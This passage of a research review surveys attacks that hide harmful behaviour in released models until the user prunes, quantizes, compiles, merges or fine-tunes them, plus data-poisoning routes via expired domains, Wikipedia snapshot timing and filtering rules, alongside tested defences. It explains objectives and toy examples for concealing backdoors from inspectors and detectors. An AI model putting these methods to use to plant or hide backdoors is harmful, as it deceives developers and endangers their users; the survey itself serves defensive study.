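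SparseGPT was harder to exploit, and the attack mostly failed even though the attacker predicted almost perfectly which weights would be deleted. When SparseGPT deleted 20% of the attacked Llama model's weights, it removed 99.7% of those that cancelled the harmful behaviour, but the rate of harmful answers rose only to 22.0%. The most likely reason is that SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's outputs close to what they were before pruning, which partly restores the cancellation. In the test that planted mentions of McDonald's, an attacked Mistral-7B mentioned the company in only 1.7% of answers after the same pruning.

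The attacker also has to decide how many weights to use for the cancellation. The published model may still misbehave if there are too few, and some may survive pruning if there are too many. For dangerous requests, 1% of the weights was generally enough, perhaps because the original model had already learned to refuse them and could easily relearn this. A model that had learned to refuse harmless requests needed at least 5% before it became helpful again.

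### Two attempts to make pruning safer

Egashira and colleagues first tried replacing the general text in the pruning methods' calibration data with 512 samples of dangerous requests and refusals. With SparseGPT at 50%, the rate of harmful answers fell from 86.7% to 3.7% for Qwen and from 89.3% to 1.0% for OLMo-2-7B. The models' average benchmark scores also fell by about 3 or 4 points. The new data made almost no difference with Wanda, where Qwen's rate went from 93.0% to 90.3% and OLMo's rose. This is plausible, since Wanda uses calibration data only to choose which weights to delete, while SparseGPT also uses it to correct the ones that remain.

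The other approach, patching, puts the lowest-scoring 5% of the weights back after pruning. It works well if the user knows which weights the attacker changed. Restoring exactly those weights reduced the attacked Llama's rate under Wanda from 92.3% to 1.3%. But a real user can compute scores only for the published model, in which the changed weights no longer rank at the very bottom. Restoring the bottom 5% of that ranking reduced Llama's rate to 35.7% and Qwen's only from 93.0% to 75.3%. A user who has the original model could compute its scores, but could also prune that model instead.

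Fine-tuning the pruned Qwen model on both general examples and refusals brought its rate of harmful answers close to zero within five training steps. General examples alone did not help. Like the special calibration data, this repair requires the user to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Someone worried about dangerous requests would probably not think to train against mentions of McDonald's.

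### A backdoor in the rounding errors of a compiler

Pruning deletes a large part of a model, so a change in behaviour is not very surprising. A compiler is supposed to preserve the model's behaviour, and the differences it introduces, described in the first section, are at most about one part in a million. Chen and colleagues, who measured these differences, also found a way to turn them into a backdoor.

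The attack uses a standard component called an activation function. A common type passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so a tiny difference around zero can decide whether a signal gets through at all. Suppose that, just before the first activation function, ordinary pictures produce a value of at most 4. The attacker designs a small patch that raises this value to about 5 when it appears in a picture. For one such picture, the original model calculates 5.000000 and the compiled model 5.000002. The attacker then builds a subtraction of 5.000001 into the model:

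| Picture | Version of the model | Value after subtraction | Value after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Either | −1 or lower | 0 |
| With the patch | Original | −0.000001 | 0 |
| With the patch | Compiled | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

A signal appears only in the compiled model, and only when the patch is present. The attacker trains the later layers to give a chosen wrong answer when the signal appears. In a real model, the attacker compares the outputs of the compiled and uncompiled versions on many pictures to find subtractions that reliably separate them.

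Chen and colleagues tested the attack on six image classifiers with three compilers, on CPUs and GPUs. The patch succeeded 100% of the time in most settings and at least 96.6% in all of them. Before compilation, its success rate was about chance. On images without the patch, the compiled and uncompiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time, and four backdoor detectors rated the uncompiled models much like clean ones. The attack also worked about 99% of the time on two small language models that classify text.

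The backdoor's success rate varied widely under compilers the attacker had not prepared for. An attacker can also deliberately make the backdoor work only on certain hardware. One model responded to the patch 99.8% of the time when PyTorch's compiler prepared it for a graphics chip, but only at chance level when the same compiler prepared it for an ordinary processor. A developer who tested a compiled copy on a laptop's ordinary processor and then deployed the model on a server with graphics chips could miss the backdoor.

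Chen and colleagues then looked for the same weakness in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which nobody had deliberately attacked. They searched for pictures that made a model's two highest scores almost equal, and checked whether compilation changed which score was highest. When it did, they replaced unimportant parts of the picture with random values for as long as the answer still changed at least 80% of the time. They call what remained a natural trigger, and found natural triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

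These triggers are less alarming than the planted backdoor because they are fairly large and work by bringing the model to a near tie between two answers, whereas the planted patch forces the attacker's chosen answer on any picture. They still show that compilation can change the answers of models that nobody has tampered with. Fine-tuning did not remove these triggers, though it reduced the planted backdoor's success rate on two ten-class models from 100% to 24% and 18%, where chance would give about 10%.

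### Merging

Model merging combines several fine-tuned models into one by averaging their weights, with no further training. Someone might merge a model that is good at mathematics with one that is good at Japanese. The models usually share a base, the original model from which each was fine-tuned. Let $\theta_0$ be the base's weights, $\Delta_1$ the changes that the attacker made to them, and $\Delta_2$ the changes in the other model. If the user gives the attacker's model a share $\alpha$ of the average, the result is

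$$\alpha(\theta_0 + \Delta_1) + (1-\alpha)(\theta_0 + \Delta_2) = \theta_0 + \alpha\Delta_1 + (1-\alpha)\Delta_2$$

Merging shrinks the attacker's change to a fraction $\alpha$ of its size and adds something the attacker has never seen. The smaller change can do more harm than the full one because a neural network passes numbers through many layers, so the effects of weights in different layers multiply. Suppose a toy model has one weight in each of two layers and misbehaves if their product exceeds 0.2. The base has the weights (0, 1) and the attacker's model has (1, 0), so both products are zero and both models are harmless. If the user averages them equally, the merged model has the weights (0.5, 0.5), with a product of 0.25, and misbehaves. The same happens for any $\alpha$ between about 0.28 and 0.72.

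Much of the work on merging attacks aims instead to make a harmful behaviour survive the averaging. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, planted a backdoor in a single uploaded model so that any merged model containing it would inherit the backdoor. Because an attacker doesn't know how the user will merge the models, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *RogueMerge*, trained against random merging shares and simulated interference from other models. They raised success rates from the 20% of earlier attacks to 100% for backdoors and 80% for jailbreaks. By default, however, their jailbreak needs no secret trigger, and they acknowledge that a defender who tests with similar prompts would measure the same success rate as the attacker.

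In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an attack that does depend on merging. It divides the harmful change between two models. Suppose a toy model refuses dangerous requests as long as at least one of two weights exceeds 2.5, and both weights start at 3. The attacker publishes one model with weights (1, 3) and another with (3, 1). Each still refuses, but their average, (2, 2), does not. In the real attack, the two changes add up to twice the change that disables refusal, so averaging the models equally produces exactly that change.

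The merged models gave harmful answers to between 71.9% and 85.4% of dangerous requests, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% when Li and colleagues merged the unmodified originals. A careful inspector would have had reason to reject the attacker's models even before merging, because the attack raised one Llama 3 model's rate of harmful answers from 1.0% to 23.3% and lowered the Mistral models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 15 points. The user must also choose both of the attacker's models and give them fairly equal shares. With a 90:10 split, the merged Mistral model's rate of harmful answers fell to 46.9%.

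### One model for thirteen procedures

Each of these attacks prepares for one kind of procedure, and preparation for one does not carry over to another. A model that misbehaved 96% of the time after NF4 quantization, using the outlier method from the previous section, did so only 1% of the time after Wanda pruning. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, who made that comparison, set out to build a model that would misbehave whichever procedure the user chose. Their objective extends the one in the first section to a whole set of procedures, $\mathcal{F}$:

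$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{ben}}(\theta) + \sum_{T \in \mathcal{F}} \lambda_T \, L_{\text{mal}}(T(\theta))$$

Here $L_{\text{ben}}$ and $L_{\text{mal}}$ correspond to $L_{\text{check}}$ and $L_{\text{attack}}$ there, $\theta$ is the released weights, and each procedure $T$ has its own weighting, $\lambda_T$.

Running every real procedure at every training step would be impossible, because there are too many methods and settings. Rounding causes a further problem. Training works by asking how a slight change in each weight would affect the result, and a slight change usually has no effect on a rounded weight. Zhan and colleagues therefore replace each procedure with a surrogate that adds a simple disturbance $\delta_T$ to the weights:

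$$T(\theta) \approx \theta + \delta_T$$

At each step, the attacker disturbs the weights, measures how far the disturbed model is from misbehaving, and uses that measurement to correct the undisturbed weights. The attacker treats the disturbance as fixed while calculating the correction, which avoids having to work out how rounding responds to a slight change in the weights.

| Procedure | Disturbance during training | What varies at random |
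|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Add bell-curve (Gaussian) noise to every weight | The noise, with a typical size of 10–30% of the layer's typical weight (5–15% for Llama) |
| Deleting single weights | Delete the smallest weights in each layer | The share deleted, from 20% to 50% |
| Deleting whole layers | Remove one or two layers | Which layers, from the second half of the model |
| Merging | Shrink the attacker's change and add noise | The attacker's share, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the noise |

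Subtracting the released model, $\theta_0 + \Delta_1$, from the merged model above gives the disturbance for merging, $-(1-\alpha)\Delta_1 + (1-\alpha)\Delta_2$. The attacker knows $\Delta_1$ but not $\Delta_2$, so uses noise in place of $\Delta_2$.

The noise used for quantization is a much cruder forecast than the intervals in the previous section. It relies only on rounding errors roughly following a bell curve overall, which Zhan and colleagues confirmed for four quantizers. For pruning, they found that magnitude pruning would also delete more than 90% of the weights that Wanda and SparseGPT delete, so its score, the simplest of the three, can stand in for the others.

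The researchers attacked four language models, with four to eight billion weights, in three ways: one attack made the model comply with dangerous requests, another made it mention McDonald's, and the third activated a backdoor that made it answer in Chinese when a certain phrase appeared. They trained one set of weights for each model and behaviour, then applied each of 13 procedures to it separately, five for quantization, five for pruning and three for merging. The attack succeeded at least 20% of the time in 137 of the 156 resulting settings. Before any procedure, the highest success rate was 13%, for a model whose original version already complied with 11% of dangerous requests.

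The 20% threshold is fairly low, but many results were far above it. The attacked Llama-3.1-8B mentioned McDonald's in 1% of its answers as released, in 97% after NF4 quantization, in 98% after magnitude pruning and in all of them after simple merging. Damage from quantization or pruning does not explain this, because in the three cases that Zhan and colleagues checked, the attacked model kept over 98% of the benchmark performance of an original model that had gone through the same procedure. However, some attacks visibly reduced performance before the model went through any procedure. Llama's score on a programming test fell from 63.4% to 47.6% when it carried the Chinese backdoor, which might well make a programmer suspicious.

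### Where the attack failed

Ten of the 19 failures involved methods that remove whole layers, although only 24 of the 156 settings used these methods. The other nine were spread evenly across quantization, the deletion of single weights, and merging. In two settings, the behaviour became rarer after the procedure. One used a layer-removal method that severely damages Phi-4-mini even without an attack. The other used a merging method called TIES, which keeps only the largest changes from each model and resolves conflicts between changes in opposite directions. It reduced Qwen3-4B's mentions of McDonald's from 5% to 1%.

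The 137 successes also include some that an attacker would not want. After one kind of quantization, Phi-4-mini answered in Chinese 54% of the time when the secret phrase appeared and 45% of the time when it did not, so users would quickly notice the problem.

To find out what each surrogate contributes, Zhan and colleagues trained Llama to mention McDonald's with one surrogate at a time:

| Surrogate used in training | As released | NF4 quantization | Wanda pruning | Layer removal | Simple merging |
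|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization noise | 0% | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deleting small weights | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Removing layers | 5% | 26% | 20% | 74% | 2% |
| Merging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All four | 1% | 97% | 47% | 5% | 100% |

Three of the four single-surrogate models responded only to the kind of procedure they were trained against. The model trained against layer removal also responded to quantization and pruning, possibly because removing a layer disturbs the model so severely that it became sensitive to damage in general. When the surrogates were combined, success after layer removal fell from 74% to 5%, probably in part because the combined training gave that surrogate only a fifth of the weight of the others to keep training stable. The test covered one model and one behaviour, so the exact numbers may not carry over to others.

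### How much the attacker has to know

The compiler attack relies on differences of about one part in a million, and it can fail if the attacker prepares for the wrong compiler. The pruning attack requires only a rough ranking of the weights. *All-in-One* requires even less, because its surrogates don't include any quantizer's rounding rule or any method's calibration data. For most of the 13 procedures, knowing the general kind of change and its approximate size was enough.

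The attack's success seems to depend most on how much the user changes the weights. In further tests on the Llama model that mentions McDonald's, it did worst when the weights changed least. It succeeded 98% of the time when Wanda deleted 30% of the weights, 47% at 20% and 2% at 10%. With GPTQ, it succeeded 99% of the time at 3 bits and 3% at 8 bits. After merging, it succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker's model made up 20% or 40% of the average, and 61% when it made up 80%, which changes the released weights less. Zhan and colleagues raised the 8-bit GPTQ result to 20% by starting from a model with planted outliers, but success after merging then fell to 43%.

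Besides size, the user's choice of calibration data can make a large difference. At 4 bits, GPTQ activated the behaviour in 16% of answers when calibrated with one common collection of web text, and in at least 82% with three other collections. A user has no way of knowing which choice is the safe one.

Random merging protected some models more than others. A merging method called DARE deletes a random part of each model's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. Against DARE, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time in all three tests on Llama, but only 18% to 34% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, where it succeeded at least 94% of the time against simple merging. The success rate of Li and colleagues' divided attack on Llama 3 similarly fell to 14.2% when DARE deleted 80% of the changes, but their Mistral version stayed above 63% at every setting.

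Zhan and colleagues also applied six compression methods that they had not prepared for. Three replace large tables of weights with products of smaller ones, one stores a fine-tuned model's changes with a single bit each, one removes rows and columns, and one, LLM-Pruner, removes groups of connected weights. Llama mentioned McDonald's in at least 96% of its answers after every method except LLM-Pruner, which gave 15%. The single-surrogate models had responded much more narrowly, which suggests that training against several different disturbances left the model behaving well only while its weights stay close to the released ones. This is discouraging for defences that simply add noise. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also moved the model far enough to trigger the hidden behaviour, though fine-tuning on programming exercises hardly triggered it at all.

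## Fine-tuning as the event that activates hidden behaviour

Fine-tuning activated the hidden behaviour in Zhan and colleagues' model only by accident, and only with some data. An attacker who wants to rely on fine-tuning cannot simulate it in advance as closely as quantization or pruning, because the user chooses the data and settings, and the order of the training examples depends on a random seed. Gloaguen and colleagues designed their attack, FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviours), specifically for fine-tuning.

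### Simulating the user's training

FAB adds a third term to the objective in the first section, and adjusts the released weights $\theta$ to make the sum small:

$$\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta,\theta_r)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,L_{\text{adv}}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta))\;+\;\lambda_{\text{noise}}\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta+\varepsilon)$$

The first term corresponds to $L_{\text{check}}$ there, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ corresponds to $L_{\text{attack}}$. KL divergence measures how far one model's predictions differ from another's, and $\theta_r$ is a well-behaved reference model. In the second term, $\mathrm{ft}(\theta)$ is the model after 50 simulated steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The third term trains the model to show the same bad behaviour after random noise $\varepsilon$ has shifted the weights. The noise stands in for the kinds of fine-tuning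 that the attacker did not simulate.

The second term is awkward to minimize. The attacker can calculate how the fine-tuned weights ought to change, but can only edit the released ones. By the chain rule, the correct adjustment is

$$J^\top\,\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta))$$

where the matrix $J$ records how a small change in each released weight would alter each fine-tuned weight. For a model with a billion weights, $J$ has a billion rows and a billion columns. FAB replaces it with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that a change in a released weight passes through fine-tuning intact. This is called a first-order approximation.

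Suppose a toy model has one weight and misbehaves when that weight exceeds 1, and fine-tuning moves the weight halfway towards 1.1. A released weight of 0.5 becomes 0.8, which is 0.2 short of the threshold. Under the approximation, the attacker raises the released weight by 0.2, to 0.7. Fine-tuning now gives only 0.9, because it halves the increase. The correction was still in the right direction, so the attacker can simulate fine-tuning again and make another. After enough rounds, the released weight settles just above 0.9, where the model is still harmless, and fine-tuning moves it just past 1.

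Each step of the attacker's training contains 50 simulated steps, which makes the attack slow, but a model with one billion weights took only about three and a half hours on a single data-centre GPU. The simulation was essential. Gloaguen and colleagues planted a hidden tendency to mention McDonald's in Llama-3.2-1B, then fine-tuned the model on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. The fine-tuned model mentioned the company in 40.1% of its answers. This fell to 11.9% without the noise term, 0.9% with five simulated steps instead of 50, and 0.2% without the simulation.

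Knowing the user's data did not help. When the attacker simulated fine-tuning on PubMedQA, the rate after the user trained on PubMedQA was only 2.1%. Simulations with a programming dataset and a mathematics dataset also each worked worst against a user who trained on that same dataset. Simulating with Alpaca, the most general of the four datasets, gave the best results against users who trained on the other three.

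### Results by dataset

The researchers then acted as users, training for 2,000 steps on one of four public datasets. The table gives the percentage of answers showing the planted behaviour.

| Model and behaviour | As released | Alpaca | CodeAlpaca (programming) | OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) | PubMedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, advertising | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
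| Phi-2, advertising | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, answering dangerous requests | 14.2 | 51.5 | 82.8 | 93.0 | 73.6 |
| The same model without the attack | 13.9 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 19.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, refusing harmless requests | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 25.2 | not tested |

Alpaca suppresses the advertising because its ordinary answers to ordinary questions train the model directly against the planted habit. It suppresses the jailbreak much less, probably because few of its examples teach a model to refuse anything. The fourth row is needed for comparison because harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards even when nobody has attacked it. Fine-tuning on programming exercises alone raised the rate of harmful answers from 13.9% to 32.6%, so FAB does not account for all of the 82.8%.

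The attack seems weakest at producing refusals, as one would expect when most fine-tuning data teach a model to answer. But the low figures partly reflect the attacker's settings. In a further test on Phi-2, the model refused in 22.5% of answers after mathematical fine-tuning when the first term had a weight of 5. With a weight of 1, refusals rose from 5.0% before fine-tuning to 83.4% after it. With a weight of 0.1, the behaviour was no longer hidden, because the model refused 95.8% of harmless requests even before fine-tuning.

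The disguise also makes the model somewhat less capable. Adding the advertising attack lowered Phi-2's score on ARC, a test of school science, from 76.3% to 66.5%. An attacker can make up for this by offering something other models lack. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.2-3B that scored 48% on a benchmark in Galician, against 42% for the ordinary model. After medical fine-tuning, their version mentioned McDonald's in 92.3% of answers.

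### What the attack needs from the user's settings

The users in these tests trained with settings close to the defaults of Hugging Face's Trainer, a widely used training program. The optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into changes in the weights) was AdamW, which adapts the size of the change to each weight. The learning rate, which scales every change, was 0.00005 and shrank steadily to zero. Gloaguen and colleagues then varied one setting at a time on Llama-3.2-1B, repeating each test five times. These are the average percentages of answers with advertising:

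| User's settings | PubMedQA | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-default | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| 10,000 steps instead of 2,000 | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| Linear schedule with warm-up | 18.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| Cosine schedule with warm-up | 17.4 | 1.1 | 11.7 |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
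| Learning rate 0.000005 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Adafactor optimizer | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| SGD optimizer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The table does not really support Gloaguen and colleagues' claim that the attack is strongly robust to the user's choices, including LoRA and the learning rate. Advertising exceeded 10% in six of the 27 results where the user departed from the near-default settings. Doubling the learning rate nearly eliminated advertising on two of the three datasets. Even warm-up, a routine precaution in which training begins with very small steps, cut the PubMedQA rate by more than half.

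Even a rate of 3% or 4% comes from the attack, because the unattacked model practically never mentions McDonald's, and it might satisfy an advertiser whose model has thousands of users. Some of the failures are also less reassuring than they look. SGD does not adapt its steps as AdamW does, and at this learning rate it probably moves the weights so little that the user's own training would fail too. The LoRA result matters more, because many people fine-tune that way to save memory. But people often use a higher learning rate with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and the table does not include that combination. The table also covers only one small model and one behaviour. A jailbreak would probably work under a wider range of settings, because fine-tuning pushes models in that direction anyway.

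The seed made little difference. Under the near-default settings on PubMedQA, the five runs averaged 43.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. The one exception in the published tests is distillation, where the user trains the model to copy another model's predictions. On mathematical prompts, the distillation runs averaged 17.0%, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points.

The randomness in fine-tuning therefore hardly hinders the attacker. The attacker needs many users to train in roughly the same way, and they do because shared software gives the same optimizer and learning rate to everyone who does not change them. A user who fixed the seed and made the whole run reproducible would be about as exposed as one who did not. Changing the learning rate might avoid activating the hidden behaviour in this particular model, but an attacker who expected a different learning rate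 or LoRA could presumably simulate that instead.

### Larger models and agents

FAB's first tests stopped at models with about three billion weights because the simulation needs a lot of computing power. Results at one model size don't reliably carry over to another. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several other attacks under uniform conditions. One type of backdoor failed completely in models with one to four billion weights, though earlier work had reported it as nearly perfect in larger models.

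In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) later applied FAB to newer and somewhat larger models. They fine-tuned each attacked model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The rate rose from 3.0% to 92.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0% to 61.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 0% to 82.5% for OLMo-3-7B. An unattacked Qwen3-4B reached 9.5% after the same training. Further fine-tuning on medical questions raised the attacked Qwen3-4B's rate to 64.5%, and subsequent fine-tuning on programming raised it to 73.0%.

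Size does not seem to be an obstacle, at least up to seven billion weights. It is unknown whether the larger models depend on default settings as heavily as Llama-3.2-1B did, because Lee and colleagues trained all three with the same optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of steps as in the original near-default tests.

They also adapted FAB to agents. Whether an agent's action is safe depends on the task, so the attacker replaces the general instruction to resemble a reference model with specific actions. For each situation, the attacker gives the agent one safe action to take before fine-tuning and one harmful action to take afterwards. Lee and colleagues planted three kinds of harm in the same model: cybercrime, disinformation and fraud. After only 100 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary software commands, the average rate of harmful actions rose from 1.0% to 98.7% in a Qwen3-4B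 agent and from 0.3% to 97.3% in Granite-4.2-8B.

The behaviour spread to situations that the attacker had not prepared. On a separate benchmark with different tools, the Qwen agent's rate of harmful actions rose from 27% to 89%. An inspector using that benchmark might have rejected the model at 27%, but the increase is still large. The learning rates here were lower than the Trainer's default. Granite's was 0.00001, at which the original advertising attack almost disappeared, so low learning rates do not protect against every such attack.

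### Backdoors in image models that fine-tuning restores

An earlier, simpler method uses no simulation. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) first trains an image classifier to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a small pattern appears in the picture. It then trains the classifier to ignore the pattern, but changes only some of its layers. The other layers still carry the backdoor, and the altered ones compensate for it. An inspector who tested the released model with the secret pattern would find nothing wrong, but any later training is likely to disrupt the compensation and bring the backdoor back.

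In a ResNet18 classifier, the pattern worked on 97.1% of images after the first stage, 0.07% after the second, and 94.1% after a user had fine-tuned the model on 5,000 new images. Other combinations of model and pattern had lower rates after fine-tuning, such as 58.2% for EfficientNet-B0 and 48.5% for VGG16 with a less visible pattern. Shin and Park usually fine-tuned only some of the layers, and when they fine-tuned more of them, the rate occasionally fell below 10%.

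Full fine-tuning for a new task is a harder test, because it can overwrite the backdoor altogether. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, attacked vision encoders, general-purpose networks that people download and adapt to their own kind of picture. Their attack has three stages:

1. Fine-tune several copies of the encoder on data resembling the user's, and search for a faint pattern that fools all of the copies but not the original.
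2. Train the encoder on the user's probable task and on the backdoor together.
3. Train it to stop reacting to the pattern, while changing as little else as possible.

The first stage does the same job as FAB's simulation. A pattern designed on one simulated copy was unreliable, and the benefit of adding copies levelled off at about five. The second stage matters because fine-tuning tends to erase what conflicts with the new task. If the encoder has already learned the task alongside the backdoor, the user's training has less to change. Jin and colleagues saved several versions during this stage, and those that were better at the legitimate task generally kept more of the backdoor after fine-tuning.

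With a ResNet-50 encoder and aerial photographs, the attack made the user's fine-tuned model label 87% of the altered pictures as parking lots, compared with almost none before fine-tuning. The low rate before fine-tuning is weak evidence of good concealment, because the released model classified only 2.1% of ordinary aerial photographs correctly, about the same as guessing. Jin and colleagues also tried FAB on this encoder, and its success rate fell from 97% before fine-tuning to 22% after, the opposite of what an attacker wants. FAB was designed for language models, so this result is stronger evidence that the method transfers poorly to images than that FAB itself is flawed.

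Unlike FAB's attacker, who does best by simulating general data, this attacker has to anticipate the user's task. A different collection of aerial photographs was close enough. When the attacker prepared with one set and the user trained on another, the pattern still made the model label 87% of pictures of other things as parking lots. When the attacker prepared with photographs of house numbers, the pattern changed 45% of answers if the user trained on more of them, but only 0.04% if the user trained on handwritten digits, even though the ten possible answers were the same. In a single test with LoRA, on house numbers, the attack succeeded 55% of the time, so it can survive at least one setting that badly weakened FAB's advertising.

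### Defending the model while it trains

The obvious precaution is to mix some refusals of dangerous requests into the fine-tuning data. Lee and colleagues found that adding 50 such examples reduced harmful answers to 0.5% or less in all three of their language models. But the models then also refused 20% to 56% of harmless requests.

In their own method, the user collects harmful requests before fine-tuning, records the released model's responses, and has the model write a harmless version of each request. The recorded responses can serve as examples of good behaviour because the released model must behave well to pass inspection. At each training step, the program estimates the weights the step would produce. It adds a penalty if the recorded refusal would become less likely for the harmful request, or more likely for the harmless version, than it was at release. Otherwise training proceeds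 as usual.

Harmful answers fell to between 1% and 2%, refusals of harmless requests stayed between 2% and 7.6%, and the models learned mathematics about as well as they did without the defence. For the language and multimodal agents, harmful actions averaged at most 14.2%, compared with up to 93.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. However, the user has to supply the harmful requests, and so must know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, as with the repairs for pruned models.

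## Collecting and filtering training data on a known rule and schedule

Most of the data for training a model from scratch come from strangers' websites, whereas fine-tuning data usually come from the user. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change the resulting model. A developer building a large dataset typically copies web pages, removes duplicates, scores the rest for quality, sometimes removes statistical outliers, and shuffles what is left before training. Much of this process follows published rules, and some follows a published timetable.

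### Lists of links

Developers often publish large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, because sharing the pictures would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the developers compiled the list. The pictures may have changed by then, so a model can learn from pictures the developers never saw. An outsider can also read the list to see exactly which addresses every user will visit.

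In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues measured how much of a list of image URLs an attacker could control by buying expired domains. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either that list or the larger COYO-700M. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

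An attacker who buys web addresses listed in a dataset can replace the pictures but not the captions, which can be enough to make a model mislabel a chosen picture. To make the model mistake that picture for an apple, the attacker buys addresses of pictures whose captions mention apples and serves the chosen picture at all of them. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) for each of ten target pictures. The trained model mislabelled 60% of the targets. In a similar test, a filter for sexual and other unsuitable images flagged about 90% of harmless target pictures.

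The researchers also bought some of the expired domains, served no images, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no sign that anyone had done so.

Their remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash with each address. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so the downloading program can discard any picture that does not match. Six of the ten datasets they studied now come with hashes, and the most popular downloading program has an option to check them. However, three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had none.

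Checking hashes also discards usable data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the older Conceptual Captions 3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Websites often resize and re-encode their pictures, which changes their hashes. A looser fingerprint would tolerate such edits, but an attacker can design a picture to fool it. No hash protects against a picture that was malicious from the start, such as one that turns into a different image when downscaled.

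### Wikipedia's timetable

Forecasting when a Wikipedia snapshot will reach a given article, the trick mentioned in the first section, takes only simple arithmetic. The English edition starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, and several programs copy the articles in numerical order, which takes nearly a day. Let $t_0$ be the time when a snapshot starts and $t_i$ the time when it reaches article $i$. The attacker's forecast is

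$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_i^{\text{prev}} - t_0^{\text{prev}})$$

where "prev" marks the times from the previous snapshot. If the last snapshot reached an article five hours after starting, the next one probably will too. Carlini and colleagues found such forecasts accurate to within about half an hour in most cases. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but about 32% of reversions take more than an hour. Combining the two, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into at least 6.5% of English articles, if Wikipedia did not ban the attacker or limit the speed of editing. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

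One proposed defence is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. An attacker would then have to keep a bad edit in place all day to be sure of success. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, so the defence would protect a share of

$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%$$

of articles. That leaves about 10% exposed, which is oddly more than the 6.5% the attack was supposed to reach without the defence. The two figures are not really comparable, since 6.5% is a deliberately cautious minimum and 10% comes from an average. But they do not establish how much random order would help, and an attacker who repeats the edit from new accounts would weaken it further.

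The other proposal looks better and needs no randomness. Wikipedia would copy each article, wait a day, and apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. Extending the correction window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

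Most text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has no moderators and no trusted earlier copy. People have openly poisoned it since 2023. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that website owners use against AI companies. One, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. Others, called tarpits, trap web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three websites that serve such material, and one tarpit page from early 2025 reached FineWeb, a published training dataset. This is still a very small amount, and the tools' own developers ran all three websites. The one independent Poison Fountain site that the researchers checked had left no trace in Common Crawl.

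### Removing duplicates

Developers remove duplicates because models tend to memorize repeated text. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) distinguishes programs that look for exact copies from those that also catch near-copies, and programs that keep one copy from those that delete them all. Under the delete-all rule, an outsider who publishes a near-copy of a page can predict that both will be removed. The paper describes a privacy attack that uses this dependence between records to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. In principle, the same rule would let someone remove a rival's page from the dataset.

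Little evidence exists about poison designed to survive deduplication. *Data Duplication* (2025) describes near-copies that look different to a person but similar to a model, though it uses them to disrupt unlearning, the removal of a record's influence from a trained model. Poison Fountain, which generates new text for every request, provides some indirect evidence. Of the 2,000 responses that Zhang and colleagues collected, 98% were unique, so a search for exact copies would remove very few of them.

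### Scoring pages for quality

Many quality filters are simple rules with published thresholds. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) lists a common set, which includes requirements that a page have 50 to 100,000 words, an average word length of 3 to 10 letters, and at least two very common words. Anyone can check a page against such rules before publishing it.

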